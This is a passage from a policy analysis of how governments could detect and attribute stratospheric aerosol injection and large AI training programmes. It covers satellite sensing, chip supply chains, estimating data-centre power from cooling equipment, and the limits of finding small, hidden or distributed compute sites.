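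European scientists have designed a better instrument, called CAIRT, which would detect both the gas and the droplets by their infrared glow. Sellitto and colleagues tested the design on a simulated programme that begins in 2034. Along one stretch of orbit, the simulated sensor measured 0.4 and 3.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in two clouds that contained 0.5 and 3.4 tonnes. Because the test used monthly averages of the simulated atmosphere, it does not really show that CAIRT could find a release within hours or days, as they conclude. A real plume would start as a narrow streak that the satellite might miss. The European Space Agency did not choose CAIRT for its next mission. Several of the satellites that now observe the stratosphere will stop working in the next few years, so coverage may decline before it improves.

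### Finding the haze and finding the cooling

A government might check whether the Earth has become cooler than expected, instead of observing the stratosphere. This method is much slower, because temperatures vary from year to year for many other reasons.

Climate scientists look for such a signal with a method called fingerprinting. In simplified form, they write the temperature record as

*T* = *a* × *W* + *b* × *C* + noise

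where *W* is the warming that a climate model predicts from greenhouse gases and *C* is the cooling that it predicts from the aerosols. They then estimate *a* and *b* from the data. If the uncertainty range for *b* excludes zero, they have detected the cooling.

Researchers have tried this on an imaginary programme that releases 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, equal to one Pinatubo eruption every four years. They had no real record, so they treated a run of one climate model as the real world and used a different model to predict *W* and *C*. They made 44 such comparisons with five models, and in 64% of them detection took 25 years or more.

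The result depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. When they smoothed the temperatures by fitting a trend to the previous 14 years, 66% of the comparisons needed fewer than ten years. When they kept the same smoothing but used a statistical test that looks for a departure from steady warming, the share rose to 80%. Two competent teams could therefore disagree for more than a decade about whether the same programme was having any effect. The researchers also knew the year in which the releases began and roughly what cooling to expect, which a suspicious government would not know.

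SAGE III-type satellite sensors can detect injections of five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Satellites would probably find the haze within a year or two, long before temperature measurements could be used to confirm the cooling. So a government could prove that another state was injecting aerosols without being able to prove that they had changed the climate.

Because of that gap, if a monsoon fails in the third year of a foreign programme, the affected country will be tempted to blame the aerosols, and nobody will be able to settle the matter. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which natural swings in regional climate exceed the effect of the aerosols for years or decades. Employees of Stardust, a company developing an injection system, wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in warning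 customers that they may not notice any cooling. But the global temperature simulations support the same conclusion, and regional temperatures are noisier than the global average.

### Fifty thousand flights a year

A large programme would also need an air force of sorts. Assume that each aircraft carries 20 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The number of flights then follows from the amount released:

| Sulphur dioxide a year (tonnes) | Flights a year | Flights a day |
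|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 137 |
| 5 million | 250,000 | 685 |

At a million tonnes a year, the operator would need 46 aircraft, plus spares, if each flew three times a day without a break. About 110 tanker lorries, each carrying 25 tonnes, would have to reach the runways every day. A big international airport handles several times as many flights, so the number alone might not look strange. Industry uses sulphur everywhere, so that would not look strange either. The aircraft would, because ordinary airliners cannot climb high enough in the tropics, and the few existing aircraft that can were built for research or spying and carry little. A fleet of large, long-winged aircraft that all fly up to 20 kilometres and come back empty would have no obvious civilian purpose, so in Vaynman and Volpe's terms it would be easy to distinguish.

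In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) ask which states could build such a fleet. They consider an extreme case, a programme that makes the world 1°C cooler by mid-century than it would otherwise be. It would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft of a type that does not yet exist. Only a few companies can design large airframes and the engines for them. On that basis, they count ten capable states: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany.

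They doubt a billionaire could do it alone. The companies that build such aircraft depend on their home governments for orders and would not take on a project those governments opposed. The fleet would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics on both sides of the equator. Six of the ten states already have them.

This helps a great deal with attribution. A government that detected a heavy tropical haze would start with ten suspects, and it would have had years to look for prototypes, engine tests and runway building before deployment began. The location of the airfields would be weaker evidence, since France, Britain, Russia and the United States all have bases abroad.

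Horton and colleagues go further and argue that only the United States and China could carry out such a programme if others strongly objected. Their example is India, which depends on China for drug ingredients and on Russia for military equipment, and which both superpowers could pressure. They support the argument with three Cold War cases, including the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which France and China at first ignored but eventually followed. Three cases are few, and they call their conclusions provisional. The argument also raises a problem for detection, because the only known warning system belongs to the United States, which is one of the main suspects if they are right. Foreign partners would still have the readings from their own balloons, but NOAA supplies and calibrates the instruments.

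The ten-state limit applies only to very large programmes. Horton and colleagues point out that a smaller programme could still change the stratosphere worldwide while its operator claimed to cause no significant harm across borders. More countries might be able to start a smaller programme, and the superpowers might care less about stopping them.

### What a government could prove

How far a government would get through the four steps from a signal to a breach depends mostly on the size of the release.

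A test release of a few kilograms or tonnes would probably go undetected. The material would spread through the stratosphere and disappear into the natural background within weeks, and no satellite now flying could find it before then. Governments learn of such tests when someone discloses them. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American company, released two balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The releases became known because he told a journalist, which also made identification and attribution effortless. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. American operators must report weather modification to NOAA, but federal auditors have found its records incomplete, so the US government cannot be sure of hearing about every release even on its own territory.

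Releases of thousands or tens of thousands of tonnes a year fall in between. Ten thousand tonnes of sulphur dioxide would make about 20,000 tonnes of droplets. If these stayed in a belt around the tropics 2,000 kilometres wide and two kilometres deep, they would add about 1.4 parts per billion by weight. Sellitto and colleagues use 1 part per billion as a rough reference for the normal background, so the haze in that belt might double. A balloon rising through it would very likely record the change. Identifying the haze as deliberate would be harder, because a modest eruption can produce the same reading, and would depend on an aircraft reaching the plume in time. Attributing it to a state would be hardest, because one or two flights a day attract little attention and the haze would show only the latitude of the release. A government would probably need an informant, intercepted messages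 or a lucky photograph to name the state responsible.

A government should be able to detect, identify and attribute a sustained programme of a million tonnes or more. Balloons would detect the haze, satellites would confirm it if the programme reached several million tonnes, and the aircraft would reveal the operator, perhaps years in advance.

The remaining step is to judge whether the activity breaks an agreement. Governments cannot yet do this for activity of any size, because almost no agreements restrict it. A 1977 convention bans altering the environment as a weapon, but not to cool the planet. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to avoid geoengineering that might affect wildlife, except for small studies. That request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

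If governments negotiated a limit, a complete ban on large programmes would be much easier to check than a cap. To enforce a cap of a million tonnes a year, a government would have to distinguish 1 million tonnes from 1.2 million. American seismologists had a similar problem with the 150-kiloton limit. Counting aircraft might work better than measuring the haze, since the extra 200,000 tonnes would take another 10,000 flights.

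## What does a large AI programme reveal to an outside observer?

An outside observer has to look for the large amount of equipment used to train an AI model, because training releases no gas, dust or shock wave that an instrument in another country could record. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Before training can start, someone has to make and ship the chips, put up a building and connect it to a power supply.

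### Making and moving the chips

Very few companies can manufacture advanced AI chips. One firm, SMIC, makes all the high-volume chips for Huawei, the main Chinese designer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025.

The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, considers the shortage of this memory the main constraint on Huawei's output. The institute calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. An observer who can estimate the memory supply can therefore roughly estimate the maximum number of chips Huawei can make, whatever the company announces.

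Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of hoping to find secret data centres. The supply chain has few links, and they think a state would find it very hard to build a second one in secret. Several data centres can also train one model together, so finding one of them would not reveal the total. But their scheme relies on registers and inspectors, and from outside a government can only estimate production. SemiAnalysis's figures add up to about 1.3 million chips over two years. Even a 10% error would be some 131,000 chips, more than the number thought to be in Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia.

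Chips are easier to count when they cross a border. If a country suddenly imports far more of them than its declared data centres need, its partners have reason to ask where the rest went. Trade records would show little about Ascend chips, which SMIC makes in China, although they might show the imported machines and materials used to make them.

### Five methods that need no permission

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe five methods, including customs data, that they think a government could use without the observed state's consent. They call all five "national technical means", a term that arms treaties use more narrowly.

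| Method | What it could show | Earlier use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Data centres and chip factories, from their appearance and heat | The IAEA compares satellite pictures with states' nuclear declarations | It shows only the outside of a building |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and projects | The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties | A state can keep a project small and block its staff from making contact |
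| Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large number of chips | Economists compared China's energy use with its reported growth | It is coarse, and other industries use a lot of power too |
| Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips and equipment | American officials check where exported defence equipment ends up | It misses chips made at home |
| Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware | A bank's report of suspicious payments exposed an international bribery scheme | Front companies can disguise the buyer |

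Some of these precedents are weaker than they look because they rely on a government's authority in its own country. In 2016, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the US government later paid $83 million to three people who had reported the bank. They lived in the United States, where the law protected their jobs. An engineer on a secret state project would risk prison, and a foreign government could do little to protect her. Bank reports have a similar limit, because banks file them with their own governments. A payment from one Chinese state company to another may never pass through a bank that reports to the US government.

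Wasil and colleagues conclude that the five methods could plausibly detect large AI infrastructure, but might fail if a state disguised its data centres or spread its chips over many small sites. They hope to combine methods so that one detects what another misses.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many such measures. They give their highest rating, with less than a year needed to put the measure in place, to visual satellites, infrared satellites, human sources, financial intelligence and the use of intelligence to find unregistered chip factories. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 2001 attacks, and they describe the ratings as quick estimates in which they have low confidence. The ratings also concern how soon a government could start using a method, not how often it would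 catch a violation. Despite rating satellites highly, Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

The movement of experts could also provide evidence of a large AI programme. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI models, chip designs or chip factories. If many of them left their usual jobs at about the same time, a foreign intelligence service might notice.

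### Electricity and heat

A government that could measure the electricity entering a data centre could estimate how much computing went on inside. A site that drew 130 MW for 90 days would have had enough power for 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would complete about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 30 times the European Union's threshold. At 20%, they would complete half that. But they might have spent the three months only answering customers' questions, so the reading gives a rough upper limit on the size of a training run and cannot show that one took place.

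Measuring a data centre's electricity use is also hard. A single site would be too small to identify in national statistics. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts (GW) equals about 2.5% of China's average generation, so a 200 MW data centre would use about one part in 6,000. The observer needs figures for a particular power line or substation, which Wasil and colleagues expect governments to get through espionage or by installing measuring devices.

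Heat is easier to observe from a distance. A data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly and the operator keeps cooling them, while many other buildings warm up and cool down. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company SatVu has published a thermal satellite picture of a busy computing site at Rockdale in Texas. The site was mining cryptocurrency, but a government that relied on heat alone could easily have mistaken it for an AI data centre and raised a false alarm.

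The camera on the satellite that took the picture later failed. In March 2026, SatVu launched a replacement that can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres, enough to tell neighbouring buildings apart and perhaps to show which cooling equipment is running.

### Counting fans

Epoch AI has developed the most detailed public method for estimating a data centre's computing capacity from above, which it describes in its *Methodology*. The institute now covers 96 AI data centres, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 GW.

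Analysts first decide whether a building is an AI data centre. They look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A large building with nothing but lorries around it is more likely to be a warehouse. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, so analysts look for the cables coming out.

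The rest is a chain of estimates:

1. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. For this they need sharp pictures, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up. The formula comes from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
3. They add up the units and divide by an overhead factor, because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The result is the *IT power*, the electricity available to the computers.
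4. They work out which chips are probably inside from what the owner is known to have bought, assuming a delay of three months between sale and use.
5. They divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

As formulas, steps 3 and 5 are:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

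One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 211.7 MW.

Most estimates will not be that good. The heat a cooling unit removes depends on how hard it is working, and a still picture does not show how fast its fan is turning. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that fan speed alone can change the estimate by up to a factor of two. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it estimates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its analysts had adjusted the model using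 the same comparison figures, so they should expect larger errors at new sites.

A mistake in the first step can ruin the whole calculation. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat, and calculated 1.5 GW, far too high for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

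### From megawatts to chips

A server with H100 chips needs about 1 to 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip, depending on how much other equipment is counted. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives the IT power of the whole site as 237 megawatts (MW). Dividing that by the power per chip gives 182,000 to 237,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own figure, based on the Google chips it believes are there, is 199,000.

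If the power estimate is also wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 130,000 and 332,000 H100s. Even this rough estimate may be good enough for some purposes. Since 130,000 H100s could finish a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about a week, the observer can be confident that a site like Omaha can exceed the European threshold, but doesn't know whether it ever has.

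The conversion also goes out of date as chips improve. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with 395 MW, or about 0.44 kW each. The site's power would grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity by a factor of four and a half. An analyst who counted the new cooling units but still assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent would miss more than half the computing capacity.

### Memphis and Ajman

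The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres with what companies and officials said about them. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite project, so the report is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

One of the sites is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models. The cooling method gave a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. The range included the true value, but its upper end was two and a half times its lower end. A treaty partner could use this estimate to reject a claim that the site drew only 50 MW, but not to show that it had broken a limit of 300 MW.

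The site's substations allowed a closer estimate. The local utility had published a picture marking a small 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. A third substation, visible later, was about the same size as the second. Because the utility had already given the second one's capacity, analysts could guess that the third would also supply 150 MW. The utility then confirmed that xAI would receive another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW.

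Photographs of Colossus also exposed a breach of its permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 campaigners' aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and a picture from October 2025 shows 12. The photographs were enough to show the breach because turbines stand outdoors and the permits specified how many were allowed. A foreign government could not normally fly over another country to photograph the turbines, but it could count them by satellite.

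Observers used free European satellite pictures, with pixels ten metres wide, to check a builder's progress reports at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre. A picture from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, which supports the announcement. Another, from May 2024, shows fenced construction yards there five months before anyone had officially named the location.

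On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April shows parts of the site still without foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had originally promised that the centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures much better.

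### The objection to satellite pictures

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, they argue that the details an observer most wants, such as the type and number of chips and how much power they use, are hard to extract from a picture. Pictures do not show what the chips are computing. The Federation replies that pictures still give independent evidence of construction and a broad estimate of capacity.

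These positions are compatible, and the evidence supports both. Pictures can show that a building exists, when it was finished and, within a factor of two or so, how much power it can use. But the forecast growth in computing at Omaha comes largely from better chips, which would not change how the site looks from above. Little changes on the outside once the roof is on, but analysts can sometimes learn more by photographing a site before then, since the foundations may show how many rows of computers the operator plans to install.

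The Federation also concedes that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. This weakness matters more for verification than the previous one. Epoch AI usually has a lead before it buys a picture, mainly from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases (Epoch AI, 2026). In the United States, local permits then supply addresses, building plans and the size of backup generators. Even with these sources, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI has a small staff and has concentrated on the largest American sites. Intelligence agencies also have sharper satellites than Epoch AI can hire, as well as spies and intercepted messages. But a government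 watching a secretive country would lack most of the permits and press reports.

### Data centres in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) is the best public test of the method on a Chinese site. Satellite pictures show workers clearing three areas of land in October 2023. Only two of the areas later received heavy cooling equipment of the kind AI chips need.

The analysts then judged when each building started running. Many satellites record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. The analysts saw these smears on the first building in June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above another building, which still had a crane over it. By May, fans were turning there too and cars were parked outside. The cars alone showed only that people were at work, but with the fans they were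 reasonable evidence that the building had opened. Three buildings were running by August 2026, with an estimated IT power of 170 MW.

The institute had no American-style permits to consult, so it compared its figures with the capacity of other equipment on the site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the institute put the cooling capacity of four buildings at 286 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. These figures need not match exactly, because an operator may not back up everything, but they are close enough to make an error as large as the one at Fairwater unlikely.

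Estimating the number of chips was harder. At Nvidia's efficiency of 1 to 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, 170 MW would run 131,000 to 170,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates only 81,000, because Huawei's chips need about 2.1 kW for the same amount of computing. An observer who assumed Nvidia's efficiency would have overestimated the site's computing capacity by 60 to 110%. Epoch AI's estimate assumes about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, a mix it inferred from estimates of Huawei's sales. So even here, the count depends partly on what outsiders know about the chip factory.

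According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's second and much larger data centre in the United States. No plausible error in the method would account for so large a difference.

A second Chinese site shows how quickly such places can appear. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes an Al Jazeera investigation that used satellite pictures to follow construction at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. In July 2025 the land held fields and a small village. About 15 months later, the Chinese company Envision handed over a first phase of roughly 200 MW to its customers. The project relies on batteries and 420 MW of wind farms, so public grid data might miss much of its electricity use, though the turbines would be easy to photograph.

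Both sites were public knowledge. Huawei had announced the Horinger project, and local officials held a ceremony when work began. Envision publishes its plans for Ulanqab, which include room for up to a million AI processors. These cases show that outsiders can measure a Chinese data centre once they know where it is, but they are poor evidence that outsiders could find one. The search would be long because China already had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), and most were built before the current demand for AI chips. If analysts wrongly marked 5% of them as undeclared AI sites, they would have about 32 false leads to investigate.

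People with inside knowledge can supply some of what satellite images leave out. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. Unnamed sources gave the type and number of chips, and said that DeepSeek would use them to run finished models for its customers and had no current plans to use them for training. A satellite could confirm that the building exists and, later, that its fans are turning. A foreign government would have to trust the sources about the chips and their intended use, and DeepSeek could change its plans after the chips arrived.

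## How small or well hidden must an AI programme be to escape notice?

Horinger and Ulanqab are large sites that their owners announced. A state that meant to break an agreement would keep its site secret, and might manage with a much smaller one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to work out how small a secret site must be for outsiders to miss it.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of a computing limit into three tasks: stopping the owners of known data centres from doing banned work there, making sure new chips go only to known data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls.

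A small data centre is not much harder to police than a large one if inspectors know where it is. If they doubt what its chips are doing, they can, as a last resort, have the power cut. Tracking new chips also remains practical, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. But hidden chips are harder to find at a smaller site, because it looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to check.

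These judgements assume that inspectors and chip registers are already in operation, but a state that has only its own instruments starts with neither. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What disappears as a site shrinks

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
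| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Many large units, as at Horinger | Very little, apart from heavy industry and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

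The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents is still conspicuous. The computers would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they would need cooling equipment that is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building, since in the United States 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

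At 1,000, the site no longer needs cooling towers, only air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes that stand on the roof or on the ground outside, and many hospitals and hotels have the same ones. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings, so a sharper camera would not help to identify it.

Electricity use also becomes less informative as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws nearly the same power all day and night, which most commercial buildings do not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on that scale. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and a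 refrigerated warehouse or telephone exchange can use that much power. Power records also require the utility's cooperation and would not cover a site that generated its own electricity.

Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but only of the outside of a building and only where the observed state lets them fly. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery could help confirm that an underground site exists, but they have to be close to it, so an observer would need to already suspect the location.

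### Four missed data centres

The evidence that satellites can find sites down to about 10 MW comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many data centres above 10 MW the sample contained.

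Four misses are too few to establish a limit. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret without the number of sites. If there were 20, a program that misses one data centre in ten would have a 12% chance of recognising them all.

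Koopmanschap and Barten similarly warn that one analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

Their size estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to hide one, they think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect outside methods to work poorly against well-hidden sites whose staff keep secrets.

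In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a rich state could train a large model in a data centre hidden on the seabed, but only at great cost and with long delays. The main difficulty is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common faults need a technician to replug or clean a connection.

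Teague and colleagues find that an underwater site might escape notice completely once it was running, but that building and servicing it would be far more visible, because few shipyards can make the pressure-resistant hulls and only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables. They expect a cheating state to prefer a site underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines, and their finding about underwater sites does little to help a search on land.

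### How much training a small site can do

Whether a missed site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four set a numerical limit on training compute. The strictest comes from Aaron Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Another proposal sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP, and the other two set it at 10^27.

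At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s complete 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24. The same calculation gives the other times:

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
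| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

A site that looks like a hospital from the air could break the MIRI limit in a month, and one at the edge of what Clymer's program could recognise would break it in three days. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to check, because to exceed it within two years a state would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents if it kept them in one place.

The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 also restrict how fast a data centre may compute. They would ban sites faster than 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second (10,000 or 100,000 H100s), which satellites should be able to find if nobody hides them. But they would also require licences for sites starting at 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second (100 or 1,000 H100s), and a government could not expect to find an unlicensed site that small from outside.

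### Doing more with fewer chips

The size of site that matters also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these improvements make training about three times as efficient each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would then have needed only about 1,000 two years later, and could have been trained at a site with chillers like a hospital's rather than one with cooling towers.

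Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Combined with better algorithms, this cuts the power needed to train a given model by a factor of about 4.8 a year. If both trends continued, a 10 MW project would need only about 0.4 MW after two years. A hidden project could not count on all of these savings, since it might be stuck with old chips and would have to learn of the new algorithms or invent them.

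An agreement might slow this progress. Rahman (2026) assumes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that under strict rules algorithms would improve by 50% a year. The computing needed for a given model would then take nearly six years to fall tenfold, compared with about two years at the faster rate. The assumption comes from correspondence with the people who drafted the MIRI agreement, and it can't be tested because no such agreement is in force.

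Scher and Thiergart point out that better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most chips may still have the best models. A small hidden site may not worry two governments much if they only want to stop each other from pulling ahead. But if they want to stop anyone from building a system with a particular dangerous ability, any site large enough to build one matters, however far ahead the legal projects are.

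### Many small sites in place of one

A state could also divide a training run among several sites. Engineers normally put all the chips at one site because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In *distributed training*, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model for a while and then combine their changes, which requires much less communication.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one data centre of 100,000 H100s with 20 of 5,000 each. They think a state could probably hide data centres of that size, which would each draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

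Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator of distributed training and concluded that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed computing limit using only sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for 10^24 FLOP and $31 million for 10^25, but $3.8 billion for 10^26, because combining the work of more separate groups wastes more of it.

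His upper figures are a long extrapolation. The largest published run of the kind he studied used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI limit. The experiments behind his main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model, and he applies the results to as many as 250 times that number. He considers it a robust finding that distributed training can cross the limits, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the figures above 10^26 FLOP.

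Exceeding a legal limit is also easier than building a good model. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so a distributed project would have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In Rahman's simulation, a distributed run uses as much computing as the training of GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025), but an ordinary data centre could match the resulting model with less than a third of that computing. This weakens his claim that distributed training could equal current frontier models, although it does not affect the finding about legal limits.

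Dividing a project also gives the other side more chances to find part of it. If each of 20 sites has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, there is an 88% chance that at least one is found. But finding one small cluster would not necessarily expose the others. Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that a cluster belonged to a larger training run, and its owner could say that it was doing something else.

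Baker and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that thousands of consumer devices could train a model together. Checks on specialised AI chips would then be of little use. Scher and Thiergart think informants or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt to gather that much consumer equipment.

### A thousand innocent buildings

Even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms when real sites are rare. Suppose analysts examine a million buildings, five of which contain hidden AI clusters, and their method wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones. Even if they also flag all five real sites, their list will include about 1,000 innocent buildings, and each building on it will have only a 0.5% chance of containing a cluster. Checking ten buildings a week would take almost two years, and a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could cross the MIRI limit in the first month.

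Combining methods, as Wasil and colleagues propose, reduces the number of missed sites. If four independent sources of information each detect 40% of hidden sites, the chance that all four miss a site is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%, so together they detect 87%. If the cheating state defeats two of them, the other two still detect 64%.

The combination also adds up false alarms. If each source wrongly flags 0.1% of buildings, four sources will flag about 4,000 in a million. Analysts can shorten the list drastically by investigating only those buildings that at least two sources flag, but they will then miss more real sites:

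| Rule for investigating a building | Real sites detected | Real sites detected if concealment defeats two sources | Innocent buildings flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one source flags it | 87% | 64% | About 4,000 |
| At least two sources flag it | 52% | 16% | About 6 |

These figures are optimistic because real sources are rarely independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and power records as independent, but a large hospital has both big chillers and a steady demand for electricity, so it could cause a false alarm in both. The cheating state could also defeat several sources with one precaution. If it puts the chips in a military base that already has its own power supply, satellites will show nothing new, the public grid will carry no extra load, and the staff will already be used to keeping secrets.

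### Chips without a known owner

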